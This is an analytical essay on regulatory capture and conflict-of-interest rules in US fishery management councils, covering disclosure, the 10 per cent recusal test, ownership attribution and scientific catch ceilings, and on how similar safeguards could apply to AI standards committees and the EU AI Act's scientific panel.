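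Dovell accepts that catch limits are only part of what councils do. There is no scientific figure to compare with their decisions on gear rules, closed areas and how to divide the catch.

The later result isn't proof of capture either. A council that moves its limit from 30 to 10 per cent below the scientists' maximum is still within their advice, but it has used up part of the safety margin. That might be reckless for a poorly understood stock and sensible for a healthy one. The legal standard of "optimum yield" also takes into account the value of seafood and fishing trips.

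Perhaps the biggest gap in the evidence is the limited range of the data. Fishing interests held at least 56 per cent of the seats in every year that Dovell studied, and the make-up of the councils has barely changed since Okey counted it. In 2020 fishing interests held 55 of the 72 appointed seats, according to Civil Beat's 2021 article. Dovell's estimates describe what happens when a council with a majority of fishers gets a larger majority. They don't show what a council would do if fishers were in the minority, which is the change that the critics want.

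### What an AI committee would have to publish

Nobody could run either test on JTC 21 today. The committee records its formal votes only by country, so a map of ideal points drawn from them would place countries rather than people. Geography would explain the votes better than interest groups, as it did on the Pacific council, but only because the committee records nothing else. A developer could have influenced the German or French position before the vote, and the record would not show it.

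To make the tests possible, a committee that writes AI standards would have to publish at least the following:

- **Who took part and who pays them.** The list would need each expert's employer, and a consultant's main clients, for every year of the project. The fishery reports are a reasonable model. NOAA Fisheries' *2023 Regional Fishery Management Councils Report to Congress* (2024) belongs to a series that the law requires, in which the government must account each year for the balance between commercial and recreational members. The StarKist example suggests publishing the actual job along with the category.
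- **Each proposed change, including the ones that failed.** Committees that work by consensus seldom vote, so written comments would have to replace the roll call. For each comment, a researcher would need to know who made it, who supported or opposed it and what the editors did with it. National bodies would have to publish the same for the meetings where they agree their positions. Dropped proposals matter particularly, because they are what voting records usually leave out.
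- **Independent advice, dated before the committee decides.** This would play the part of the scientists' catch recommendation. Statisticians with no connection to developers might advise that a bias test needs at least 300 cases from each group. The committee shouldn't choose these advisers.
- **The committee's decision in the same units.** If the standard then asks for 60 cases, the gap is −80 per cent. If it asks for "a sufficient number", there is no gap to measure, though the committee could at least record that it received a number and left it out.

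Many clauses have no obvious number to compare. For those, a researcher could ask reviewers who don't know where each text came from to score the advice and the final clause for strictness. The scores would be less precise than catch limits in tonnes, and reviewers would disagree about some of them.

Publishing all this for one committee would still not be enough. Dovell had 518 observations for the later period and could only place the effect between 3 and 37 points. With 50 clauses of similar variability, the uncertainty would be about three times as wide, and a 20-point effect could not be distinguished from zero. One committee has only one membership at a time, so there would be nothing to compare it with. Standards bodies would have to keep the same records for many working groups, some with many developers and some with few, over several years. They could start with members' employers,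 which the national bodies presumably know already.

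## What disclosure and recusal rules catch

Fishery council members have had to disclose their financial interests since 1986, and since 1999 federal rules have also barred them from voting on some decisions that affect their own businesses. The disclosure rules are fairly good at showing the public who earns money from what. The voting rules have kept very few members from voting, mostly because Congress wrote them for members who would gain more than their competitors. They do little when a decision benefits a member's whole industry.

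### Disclosure as the price of a seat

It is normally a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a matter in which they have a financial interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation, according to a briefing that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's Office of General Counsel (2025) gave the New England council. The criminal law treats council members as government employees, so without an exemption a skipper who helped to set the season for their own boat could be prosecuted, and the council system could hardly have worked.

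In 1986 Congress required fishery council members to disclose their fishing interests, and members who file the form properly are exempt from the criminal conflict-of-interest law for most council business. In *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Financial Disclosure* (1998), the notice that set out the first voting rules, NMFS described disclosure as a condition of taking part, which would inform the public of a member's possible bias and let the member keep working. NMFS also took a broad view of which interests members had to disclose, partly to protect the members themselves. Under a narrower view, officers of fishing associations would have had no exemption and could not have joined a discussion that affected their jobs.

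People sometimes propose disclosure for AI committees as an extra safeguard. On fishery councils it took the place of a stricter one.

The disclosure form covers interests in catching, processing or marketing fish and, since the 2006 amendments, in lobbying and advocacy. Members must include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation they work for or help to run. They file it when a governor nominates them, again after taking office, within 30 days of any substantial change, and by 1 February every year. The councils post the forms on their websites. State and federal officials with council seats don't have to file. Scientific committee members must file, but the voting rules don't apply to them.

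The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated complaints from conservation groups in Hawaii about lobbying and conflicts of interest on the Western Pacific council. GAO's *Fisheries Management* (2009) recommended that the council's minutes record the financial interest behind a member's recusal as well as the recusal itself. The council changed its procedures.

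The Commerce Department's inspector general audited the wider system in January 2013. *Procedures for Review of Fishery Management Council Financial Disclosures and Recusal Determinations* (Corey, 2021), the NMFS instructions that grew out of that audit, lists its recommendations to NOAA: better guidance on disclosure, better reviews of the forms, and clearer criteria for identifying conflicts and following them up. NMFS rewrote the form as a set of questions. Its law enforcement office now checks nominees' forms for connections to fishing vessels, and its regional offices compare sitting members' forms with whatever information they can easily get.

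The NOAA lawyer who decides whether a fishery council member may vote presumes that the member's disclosure form is true and has no duty to verify it. Members who lie on the form break the law and can lose their seat, but a carefully hidden interest would probably be discovered only if somebody reported it.

### Which votes a member loses

In 1996 Congress barred members from voting on any decision that would have a "significant and predictable effect" on a financial interest they had disclosed. The NOAA lawyer who advises the council applies this by asking four questions:

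1. Is this a council decision? Approving a management plan counts, and so does asking for a change in the regulations or declaring an emergency. A vote in one of the council's committees does not.
2. Does the member have a financial interest in the fishery that the decision affects?
3. Is there a close causal link between the decision and that interest? There usually is if the decision requires new regulations, unless the effect is speculative or remote.
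4. Would the member receive an "expected and substantially disproportionate benefit" compared with others in the same sector?

The member can vote if the answer to any of these is no.

The fourth question is the disproportionate-benefit test, which the lawyers have decided by calculation since 1999. A member fails if their interest is more than 10 per cent of the catch in the affected fishery or sector, 10 per cent of the processing or marketing of that catch, or 10 per cent of the vessels using the same type of gear. Avoiding a loss counts as a benefit. The lawyer considers only the member's share, not the size of the gain.

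Basing recusal on a member's share of a fishery can have odd results. Suppose 50 boats share equally in a fishery worth $100 million a year, and the council votes to raise the catch by 20 per cent. A member who owns one boat gains about $400,000 a year but can vote, because one boat is 2 per cent of the fleet. If eight boats shared a fishery worth $800,000, the same increase would be worth $20,000 to a member who owned one of them, but that member couldn't vote, because one boat would be 12.5 per cent of the fleet. The second owner has a bigger advantage over competitors, but the first has a much stronger financial reason to want more fishing.

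The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, objected that the 10 per cent figure was "huge" and would remove any real restriction on the industry. It suggested a lower percentage and a standard based partly on the dollar value of a member's catch. The Western Pacific council thought 10 per cent was too low for small fisheries and proposed 50 per cent where there were fewer than 50 vessels. NMFS rejected both proposals. It admitted that it had no quantitative data to support the number, but judged from existing disclosure forms that 10 per cent would exclude only those current members who stood to gain or lose disproportionately.

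The present rule would probably not have stopped the council from raising the 1992 king mackerel quota, which it did before Congress restricted voting. Commercial and recreational fishers both got more fish, and the rule would have barred a member from voting only if they had more than a tenth of a sector.

After telling the council about the bar and the interest behind it, a barred member can still join the discussion, in committee and in the full council, and state for the record how they would have voted. This also troubled the ethics office, since an active participant may affect the outcome as much as a voter does. NMFS could do little about it because Congress had written the permission into the law. Congress also decided that a council's decision stands even if NOAA's General Counsel later finds that the lawyer was wrong to let a member vote or to stop one from voting.

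### The halibut vote of 2015

Someone also has to decide how much of a company's fishing counts as the member's own, which is called attribution. The 1998 regulations gave no method, so NOAA's lawyers developed "full attribution". Under this method, a member who owned any part of a company was credited with everything the company caught.

*Alaska NPFMC members appeal recusals* (Summers, 2015) describes how recusal rules kept two members of the North Pacific council from voting on a dispute between fleets in 2015. Trawlers that fish for flatfish in the Bering Sea also catch halibut unintentionally, as bycatch. Halibut had become scarcer, and the quotas for boats that fish for it had fallen sharply. Biologists expected bycatch to make up 93 per cent of the halibut removed from the Bering Sea that year. The council was about to decide whether to cut the bycatch allowance of a fleet of about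 18 trawlers by as much as half. The trawler companies could lose millions of dollars if they reached a lower limit and had to stop fishing.

David Long was a captain for Glacier Fish Company. Simon Kinneen worked for the Norton Sound Economic Development Corporation, one of six groups that hold fishing rights for villages in western Alaska. The corporation owned part of Glacier Fish through a subsidiary. NOAA's lawyers counted the connected companies' catches toward both members' totals, found that they came to more than 10 per cent of the groundfish harvest, and ruled in May that neither member could vote.

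Both members appealed, with support from Sam Cotten, Alaska's fish and game commissioner, who also sat on the council. One of their main objections was that most of the catch used to calculate their shares was pollock, and NOAA itself had said that the decision would have no direct effect on the pollock fishery. The council was mainly deciding about other fish. NOAA's deputy general counsel upheld both rulings just before the meeting, according to Undercurrent News' *NOAA reaffirms recusal ruling on two Alaska reps at North Pacific Council* (2015).

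Alaska normally had six of the eleven votes, and the rulings left it with four of nine. It isn't clear whom this helped. Coastal legislators in Alaska wanted the full 50 per cent cut, while petitioners in Washington State wanted to protect jobs on the trawlers. If Long and Kinneen would have voted like their neighbours, barring them helped the trawler companies, whose catch was the reason for barring them. If they would have voted like their employers, it helped the halibut fishers. The 10 per cent calculation doesn't show which way they would have voted.

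The regional administrator of NMFS, Jim Balsiger, also had to stay out of the vote because his wife lobbied for a group that wanted the cuts. But a deputy took his seat, so the agency kept its vote. Long and Kinneen had no substitutes, so barring them changed the balance between the states. A standards committee that adopted a recusal rule could avoid such a shift by letting each delegation name an alternate with no stake in the decision.

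### Who gets credit for a company's catch

The North Pacific council wrote to NMFS in August 2015 that full attribution was "unfair and illogical", because someone who owns 5 per cent of a company receives only 5 per cent of what it pays out. NOAA's General Counsel had rejected much the same argument in another appeal that spring, partly because a financial interest can be broader than a direct share of the proceeds.

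NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2018) proposed a compromise. Members who owned less than half of a company would be credited in proportion to their share, and those who owned half or more would still be credited with all of it, because they could probably control it. The North Pacific council also objected to this proposal. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2020), NMFS dropped the 50 per cent threshold and credited all ownership in proportion. It said it had neither the tools nor the time to investigate who really controlled a company. It had received only four comments, three of them from fishery councils, and none defended the stricter approach.

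The next table shows how the old practice and the 2020 rule treat some invented members.

| Member | Share of the catch | Credited before 2020 | Credited now | Can vote now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 40% of a firm | Firm lands 20% | 20% | 8% | Yes |
| Owns 80% of a firm but is not on its payroll | Firm lands 12% | 12% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Works for a firm | Firm lands 12% | 12% | 12% | No |
| Directs an association | Its members land 60% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

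The second and third rows could describe the same firm. Its main owner can vote on the firm's fishery, but a deckhand on an hourly wage can't. One commenter complained about this kind of result before the rule became final. NMFS replied that the law requires it to treat an employer's interests as the employee's own, whatever the job or pay.

Corey gives an example with a longer chain of ownership. A member called Jones owns 75 per cent of company A, which owns half of company B, which owns 60 per cent of company C. In a fishery with 30 boats and a catch of 100,000 pounds, Jones may not vote if credited with more than 10,000 pounds of the catch or more than three boats.

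Company A has three boats and lands 7,000 pounds, of which Jones gets 75 per cent, or 5,250. Company B has two boats and lands 5,000 pounds, of which Jones gets 37.5 per cent, or 1,875. Company C has one boat and lands 8,000 pounds, of which Jones gets 22.5 per cent, or 1,800. Jones's total is 8,925 pounds, which is under the limit for landings. But the same percentages give Jones 3.225 boats, which is just over the limit for boats, so Jones can't vote. Without company C, Jones would have exactly three boats and could vote. Full attribution would have given Jones all six boats and all 20,000 pounds.

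The last row of the table matters most for AI. NMFS has held since the 1990s that an association's financial interests are separate from those of its members, so it attributes no interests to the association's director unless the association itself owns vessels, holds fishing rights or catches, processes or markets fish. It treats consultants the same way. The New England council pointed out that a member with an interest in a lobbying or advocacy group is therefore unlikely ever to be barred from voting. The North Pacific council added that some associations may exist specifically to influence council decisions, and that their directors' pay may depend on the results. NMFS kept its position, but noted that the ordinary criminal rule might apply to a director whose pay was directly linked to an outcome.

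The 2020 change meets part of the definition of capture, since a council on which industry held most of the appointed seats asked for a looser rule and NMFS changed the rule in response. Capture also requires that the rule moved away from the public interest, which is debatable. Crediting a 5 per cent owner with a whole company's catch seems harsh, but letting an 80 per cent owner vote seems lax, and NMFS allowed it mostly because it couldn't investigate control and nobody argued against it.

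### How often members lose a vote

The law requires an annual report to Congress on recusals. NMFS's *2010 Report to Congress on the Disclosure of Financial Interest* (2011) lists none at six of the eight councils. At the other two, three members sat out about six votes. Dale Myer, who worked for a company that fishes for whiting, sat out votes on three motions about the whiting fleet at the Pacific council. At the Western Pacific council, Sean Martin, president of the Hawaii Longline Association and part-owner of several longline vessels, sat out two votes, and David Itano, who was involved in a tuna study, sat out a vote on funding it.

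All three did this voluntarily, and no council reported a request for an official ruling. The rule may not have covered some of these votes, since a recommendation to fund research, for example, isn't on the list of council decisions.

NOAA's *2022 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2023) lists one member who could not vote because of the 10 per cent rule. Cora Campbell of the North Pacific council worked for Silver Bay Seafoods, which had processed more than 10 per cent of the fish landed on shore under a rockfish programme that the council was changing.

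NOAA's *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2024) has the most recent annual figures easily available. It lists one recusal nationwide in 2023, which wasn't based on the 10 per cent rule. John Gourley, a Western Pacific member, owned a company with a NOAA contract to collect data on bottomfish in the Northern Mariana Islands. When the council set catch limits for those fish, NOAA's lawyers decided this could affect the company's work under the contract. They applied the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which kept Gourley out of the discussion as well as the vote.

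The North Pacific council shows most clearly how rarely the 10 per cent rule applies, because a NOAA lawyer prepares an analysis for every meeting there. The lawyers identified seven council decisions in 2022 and ten in 2023. With seven appointed members, there were about 119 occasions on which a member could have been barred from voting, and this happened only once, to Campbell.

Other councils are less systematic. The 2020 rule told each NMFS region to publish a handbook explaining how it decides recusal cases, and the drafts were due for review by October 2023. In December 2025 the New England council's lawyers told members that the timeline was unclear. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) posted a memo on recusals nine days before its December meeting began. This is useful because it gives other members and the public time to object.

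A low count doesn't prove that the rule is too weak, because many fisheries have dozens of boats and few people own a tenth of a fishery. Some people with very large interests may not seek a seat, and governors may avoid nominating them. But about a third of the respondents in the survey by Eagle and colleagues remembered a vote that a colleague should have sat out. Some of them may have been thinking of votes before the rule took effect in 1999, though probably not all were. The rule therefore seems to have missed conflicts that members themselves noticed.

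### A 10 per cent rule for AI

Suppose a body that writes AI rules applied the fishery rule to companies that build AI systems, and was considering two measures. The first would require testing of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and would apply to five developers. The second would set a general record-keeping standard for 4,000 firms, the largest of which has 6 per cent of the market.

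| Member | Testing duty (5 developers) | Record-keeping standard (4,000 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of one of the five developers | Can't vote (one firm in five is 20%) | Can vote (6% of the market at most) |
| Director of a trade association whose members include all five | Can vote (0%) | Can vote (0%) |
| Consultant whose main client is one of the five | Can vote (0%) | Can vote (0%) |

The rule would work best on the testing duty. If the committee moved the computing threshold to cover two developers instead of five, the other three would gain a lot at their rivals' expense, which is the sort of conflict Congress had in mind. The developers' employees could still explain what the tests cost and which models a threshold would cover. This is close to the split between advising and deciding that some reformers want.

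The rule would let every developer on the committee vote for a weaker record-keeping standard, even if it saved each firm $50,000 and the industry $200 million. Poor records would mainly harm people outside the industry, so the developers would share an interest that conflicts with the public's. The rule would miss this conflict because it compares each firm with its competitors.

The five developers could also get around the rule on the testing duty by sending an association director or a consultant, who would represent the same interests and keep the vote. On JTC 21 the companies might not have to change much, since some of its members already work for consultancies.

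An AI body could close this gap by crediting an association's director with the combined share of all its members, and a consultant with a portion of each client's share. A consultant who earned 60 per cent of their income from a developer with 20 per cent of the market would then be credited with 12 per cent and lose the vote. The change would also disadvantage associations of small firms. If 1,000 of the 4,000 firms belonged to one, its director would be credited with 25 per cent of them, though no single member had much to gain.

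Shareholdings would need different treatment too. An academic might hold $2 million of stock in a developer worth $500 billion. Proportional attribution would credit this person with 0.0004 per cent of the company, far too little to trigger a 10 per cent rule, although the stock might be most of their savings. A dollar limit, like the one the ethics office suggested in the 1990s, would catch this holding and would be easier to apply to shares than to fish.

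Someone would also have to define the market, as the argument about pollock showed. Three companies might each sell 30 per cent of the hiring software in Europe and less than 1 per cent of all AI systems. Their employees couldn't vote on a standard for hiring software, but they could vote on a general standard with a clause about hiring. Companies would have good reason to argue for broad definitions and broad standards, so the person who decides should not answer to the committee. The fishery system gets this roughly right by giving the job to a government lawyer.

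A stricter recusal rule would drop the comparison with competitors and bar members from voting on any requirement their employer would have to meet. On the fishery councils, this would have disqualified most appointed members from many votes, which is presumably why Congress didn't adopt it. An AI standards committee could adopt it more easily if enough people without that conflict took part, but few do now, and they have less time.

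None of this would work unless members first disclosed their employers and clients.

### Recusal where nobody votes

Most AI standards committees draft by consensus. By the time JTC 21's national delegations vote, the experts have already written the text, so a rule that applied only to the formal vote would catch almost nobody. The fishery rule has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover votes in a council's committees. NMFS left those votes out because they don't bind the council, but a full council may well adopt its committee's recommendation with few changes.

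Recusal in a drafting group would have to limit something other than a vote, most obviously the power to block. Consensus usually means that nobody keeps up a serious objection, so a developer's expert who refuses to accept a clause can delay it for months or get it weakened in exchange for dropping the objection. The group could let that expert speak and record the objection in the minutes, but not count it when deciding whether there is consensus. The fishery council equivalent is a member who is barred from voting but states how they would have voted.

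This might matter more than recusal does on a fishery council, because one persistent objector can hold up a consensus, while one vote among eleven seldom changes the result. If five of a group's 20 experts worked for the five developers in the example above, the other 15 could settle the testing duty without them. Doing so would also put more weight on the judgement of the chair or whoever else decides which objections count, so that person shouldn't work for a developer either.

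Ignoring a barred expert's objections doesn't stop that expert from writing the clause, choosing the measure or supplying the data. The group could bar anyone with a disqualifying interest from editing or chairing work on the affected clauses, while still letting them submit written evidence and comments. Li found that committees lose knowledge when they exclude people with ties, and this rule would keep some of it, although written comments are a poor substitute for an engineer who can answer questions on the spot.

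The fishery rules go further for matters "primarily of individual concern", such as a contract in which a member has a financial interest. The New England lawyers gave two other examples: a job that depends on the outcome of a motion, and a proposal that focuses specifically on one member's financial interest. In these cases the member may not take any part, so they can't speak in the discussion or even say how they would have voted.

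Standards committees could adopt this almost unchanged. It would apply if a draft clause required a testing tool that only one company sells, or described a procedure so narrowly that only one company's product already met it. The company's expert would leave the room only for that clause. It could also apply to a firm with a contract to test models for an AI safety institute if the committee were deciding how much testing the law should require. That firm would be in much the same position as Gourley's.

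## Limits set by scientists that the council cannot exceed

Recusal rules only work if someone can tell which members have a stake in a vote. In 2006 Congress added a safeguard that does not depend on who votes. A council must set an annual catch limit for each stock it manages, and the limit cannot exceed the catch its scientific committee recommends. According to the Congressional Research Service, the recommendation can also come from a separate peer review. The rules exempt fish that live less than a year and stocks that several countries manage by agreement.

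Frulla and Gehan (2010), two Washington lawyers, wrote in *Avoiding political science*, a column in the trade magazine *National Fisherman*, that Congress borrowed heavily from the practice of Alaska's North Pacific council when it wrote the law. The change was bigger for the New England and Mid-Atlantic councils, whose scientific committees had mostly reviewed other people's work while teams of federal, state and council experts did the routine calculations.

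### From an overfishing level to a catch limit

Miller, Jones and colleagues set out the steps in a 2018 policy statement for the American Fisheries Society, a scientific society. The scientific committee first estimates the overfishing level, which is the most boats can catch without fishing the stock faster than it can sustain. It then subtracts a buffer for scientific uncertainty to get the catch it recommends. The council sets its limit at or below that figure, and may go lower if it doubts that boats will stop in time. If boats exceed the limit, the council has to respond, sometimes by deducting the excess from a later year's quota.

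The size of the buffer depends on how wrong the estimate might be and on how much risk of overfishing the council will accept. A common formula is

recommended catch = overfishing level × e^(zσ)

Here σ is the size of the error in the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and z is the point on the standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the accepted risk. The formula assumes that the error is lognormal, so the true figure is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it.

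Suppose the committee estimates an overfishing level of 1,000 tonnes, with σ at 0.36. The true level has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 700 and 1,430 tonnes. If the council accepts a 40 per cent chance of overfishing, z is −0.253. Multiplying z by 0.36 gives −0.091, and e to the power −0.091 is 0.913, so the committee recommends a ceiling of about 913 tonnes. If the council accepts a 45 per cent chance, z is −0.126 and the ceiling rises to about 956 tonnes. The next table shows other cases.

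| Accepted chance of overfishing | Ceiling if σ is 0.36 | Ceiling if σ is 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 739 tonnes | 546 tonnes |
| 30% | 828 tonnes | 686 tonnes |
| 40% | 913 tonnes | 833 tonnes |
| 45% | 956 tonnes | 913 tonnes |

The council chooses the accepted chance of overfishing. Federal guidelines tell each council to write a risk policy, with advice from scientists and other interested people, before the committee works out its recommendation. A member who wants a bigger catch can therefore argue for a looser policy without disputing the scientists' estimate. Raising the accepted chance from 40 to 45 per cent adds 43 tonnes, or nearly 5 per cent, to the recommended catch, and the committee has to apply the looser policy. The accepted chance must be below 50 per cent, but choosing 49 per cent would leave a buffer of only 9 tonnes.

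Miller and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength, because a council can take more risk with a plentiful stock and less with a depleted one. Biology can't determine how much risk is worth taking, so someone has to decide. But fishing interests hold most of the appointed council seats, so many of the people deciding would gain from taking more risk.

The error estimate can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues think most stock assessments understate their uncertainty. If the committee uses an error estimate of 0.36 when the true figure is 0.72, its 913-tonne ceiling carries a 45 per cent chance of overfishing, rather than the 40 per cent it calculated.

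### The scientists still work for the council

Under federal rules, each council appoints its own scientific committee. Members must have strong scientific or technical credentials and be federal or state employees, academics or independent experts, according to eCFR's *Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC)* (2010), the government's online copy of the regulation.

Crosson (2012), in *The impact of empowering scientific advisory committees to constrain catch limits*, examined the new system using principal–agent theory, a branch of economics that studies how a principal can get an agent to do what the principal wants when the agent usually knows more about the job. Crosson shows that the committees are still agents of the councils. To set a limit, the two must now discuss at length how much risk to accept, how large the buffers should be and what to do when data are scarce. These discussions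 have produced explicit rules for calculating the biological ceiling on the catch.

Critics of the councils would probably welcome scientists who sometimes ignore the council's wishes, since the council has a stake in the answer, although principal–agent theory usually treats such behavior by an agent as the problem. The council can no longer overrule its scientists, but it can choose different ones when their terms end and press its views during the dialogue.

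The explicit rules make this harder to do quietly. Anyone who knows the overfishing level, the error and the accepted risk can calculate what the recommendation should be and ask about any difference. A council that wants a larger catch of one fish this year would also have to rewrite a policy or find a reason to depart from it. Neither the rules nor Dovell's comparison, which takes the recommendations as given, shows whether the dialogue has raised or lowered them.

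### The industry's objections

Frulla and Gehan were writing after the New England and Mid-Atlantic committees had made their first attempts at the new job. They complained that many of the scientists lacked detailed knowledge of the fisheries, though a single decision could affect thousands of jobs. The committees also met separately from the councils, often by teleconference, so the people who knew each fishery best had little chance to correct mistakes. The lawyers gave three examples, all from healthy fisheries:

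- **Red crab.** The New England committee based its recommended catch for 2010 on a single year's landings. These were the lowest on record, because demand was poor, and said little about the number of crabs. Scientists normally use several years.
- **Spiny dogfish.** Federal scientists told the Mid-Atlantic committee that it had to keep to the lower fishing rate for a recovering stock, because the government had not officially declared dogfish rebuilt. The lawyers replied that the government had done so in 2007, and that legal questions were for the council anyway. The advice stopped the councils from considering a larger quota.
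- **Atlantic herring.** The committee decided to hold the 2010 catch at its current level, but then had to decide whether "current" meant the latest year or an average of three, five or seven years. The options ran from 90,000 to 109,000 tonnes, all well below the overfishing level of 145,000. According to the lawyers, members' personal attitudes to risk guided the debate.

The herring complaint is the strongest. If the error in the herring estimate was also 0.36, a catch of 90,000 tonnes carried about a 9 per cent chance of overfishing and a catch of 109,000 tonnes about 21 per cent. In choosing how many years to average, the scientists were choosing how much risk to accept, which was still a value judgement after it was taken away from fishers.

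Frulla and Gehan proposed that every management plan should contain an objective formula for the buffer. Crosson found that the councils and committees were developing roughly this. Frulla and Gehan also wanted the committees to meet alongside their councils, which the federal rule issued that September requires "to the extent practicable". But they thought scientists should only explain any uncertainty the formula didn't cover, and councils should make the final decisions. That would have given the councils back some of the discretion that Congress had just taken away.

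### Overfishing fell, but many stocks are still depleted

The government keeps one list of stocks subject to overfishing, meaning boats are catching them too fast, and another of overfished stocks, which are already too small. Catch limits act directly on overfishing and more slowly on overfished stocks.

When Miller and colleagues were writing, the government's latest report listed overfishing in 30 of the 317 stocks of known status, or 9 per cent. That was over ten fewer stocks than a decade earlier. By the end of 2024 the figure was 23 out of 372, or 6 per cent, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. The agency published its 2025 figures on 30 October 2026 (NOAA Fisheries 2026). Eight stocks had left the overfishing list and none had joined it, leaving 15, the fewest ever (Strout 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*).

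Strout describes the 15 stocks as 4 per cent of the 522 that the agency tracks, but 15 is about 3 per cent of 522. At the end of 2024, the overfishing status of 150 of the 522 was unknown, so the 4 per cent is presumably a share of the rest. The official claim that 96 per cent of US stocks are free of overfishing probably also leaves out the stocks of unknown status. Grimm (2026) made that claim in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* as a senior official of NOAA, the service's parent agency.

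Rebuilding has gone less well. At the end of 2024, 42 of the 263 stocks with a known population status (16 per cent) were overfished. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a critical review by the environmental group Ocean Conservancy, counts 52 stocks rebuilt by 2025 but cites a NOAA analysis in which 65 per cent of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or shrinking populations. Less fishing may not be enough for some of them. NOAA Fisheries says pollution, disease, damaged habitat and changing ocean conditions can also reduce populations.

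The fall in overfishing didn't noticeably reduce the total US catch. Miller and colleagues say that landings had stayed at about 4.4 million tonnes for 27 years. The effects were uneven, though, and some fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico had very short seasons or closed completely.

### How much of this the ceiling explains

Miller and colleagues argue that overfishing fell partly because scientists set the maximum catch and councils divide it. That is plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect of separating these roles. Congress had already defined and banned overfishing in 1996, and the 2006 act that gave scientists the last word on the maximum also required annual limits and consequences for exceeding them. All eight councils came under the new rules at about the same time, so there is no council without them to use as a comparison.

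In Dovell's data, councils exceeded their scientists' advice in fewer than one case in ten before 2010, so a ban on doing so could have changed few decisions directly. The ban may still have mattered for stocks outside the sample, which favoured species with good records, and for stocks that had no scientific recommendation until the law required one. Requiring a recommendation may have had more effect than forbidding councils to exceed it.

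Some of the improvement has little to do with the councils. Two of the eight stocks that left the overfishing list in 2025, Atlantic blue marlin and a Pacific stock of silky shark, swim through many countries' waters and come under international agreements. The only stock the government declared rebuilt in 2024, Pacific bluefin tuna, recovered after several countries agreed to catch less of it. Scientists also revise their methods, and a 2024 assessment that used a more cautious threshold classed western Atlantic sailfish as overfished.

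Fishers also have to stay within the limit. About 91 per cent of stocks stayed within their catch limits in 2024, but blueline tilefish in the South Atlantic went onto the overfishing list that year because boats caught too many, then came off it in 2025. Recreational fishing is especially hard to control because anglers take their catch home without anyone weighing it at a dock. Ocean Conservancy says that recreational fishers in some fisheries routinely exceed their limits. They have 80 per cent of the greater amberjack quota in the Gulf, so keeping the catch there within a scientifically sound limit depends mostly on people whom officials can't easily count.

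The 2006 reforms as a package probably reduced overfishing, because annual limits act directly on the catch and overfishing declined for more than a decade. How much of that decline came from the scientists' ceiling alone is unknown. The evidence that the reforms helped rebuild fish stocks is weaker.

The system also depends on scientists continuing to measure the fish. Ocean Conservancy reports that NOAA Fisheries has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 staff since early 2025, and that NOAA's research ships have recently spent only about half the days at sea they need to. The agency still completed 183 stock assessments in 2025, slightly more than the year before, so that number has not yet fallen. But the national report on 2024, which normally comes out in spring, was still not out when the group published *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) at the end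 of October.

Gaps in measurement have already caused harm off Alaska, where the binding recommendation began. Scientists surveyed the Gulf of Alaska with trawl nets only every other year, so they were slow to notice the decline in Pacific cod. The stock collapsed and the fishery closed.

### What an AI version would need

A scientific ceiling on an AI standard would require something measurable. Suppose legislators decided that hiring software may wrongly reject at most 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and testers tried each program on 300 people known to be qualified. A program exactly at the legal limit would reject 30 of them on average, but the number would vary by chance from test to test. If the pass mark were a maximum of 28 wrong rejections, it would pass about four times in ten. If the maximum were 23, it would pass about one time in ten. The difference between 30 and the pass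 mark serves the same purpose as the buffer in a catch limit.

Developers on a committee would have reason to prefer 28, and the fishery rule would let them choose it indirectly by setting the accepted risk. An AI version could avoid this by having a public authority set the accepted risk. The authority would have to set the 10 per cent limit anyway, because nothing in nature determines that limit in the way a fish's breeding rate determines the overfishing level. Scientists would then work out a pass mark from the accepted risk and the limit, and the committee could adopt a stricter mark but not a looser one.

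Some qualities would be much harder to measure than wrong rejections, and a law that required a number for each would produce some bad ones. Fishery managers have had this problem. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of assessed stocks have poor data, and a simulation study in which many of the methods designed for such stocks performed badly. They suggest that Congress relax the requirement to set a full range of limits for every stock. For AI, it would make sense to start with the few quantities that testers can already measure well and leave the others to ordinary drafting.

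The scientists would also need their own staff and direct access to the AI systems. A fishery council's scientific committee depends on a much larger government agency to survey the fish and assess the stocks. Miller and colleagues opposed relying on catches that anglers report through phone apps, because without a complete list of anglers nobody can tell how those who report differ from those who don't. A developer that chooses which test results to share creates much the same bias, and developers have a stronger motive than anglers to report selectively.

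Test results would also need to be recent. Miller and colleagues point out that data recent enough for managing the ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 200 years, may be of little use for anchovies, which live for less than four. Companies update AI models far more often than every four years, and a test result could be out of date before a committee finished debating it, so staff would have to retest models after important updates.

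Finally, the scientists' figure would need legal force. In Europe, the Commission could provide this by refusing to cite any harmonised standard with a looser pass mark than the scientists advised, just as it already refuses to cite standards that fall short of the law. It could announce the figure in its request to the standards bodies, so that the committee knew the limit before it started drafting.

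### The EU's scientific panel

The closest existing body is probably the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They have experience in areas including advanced AI, technical auditing and industry, and serve renewable two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's explanatory guide, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, says that at least 80 per cent must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, with no more than three from any one country.

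The independence rules for the European Commission's panel of AI experts are stricter in some ways than those for fishery scientists. Agence Europe reported in March 2025 (*European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*) that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, even as a consultant, at any time during their term. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest and appoints the chair on the recommendation of a majority of members. Developers therefore don't choose the panel's scientists, whereas fishery councils choose theirs.

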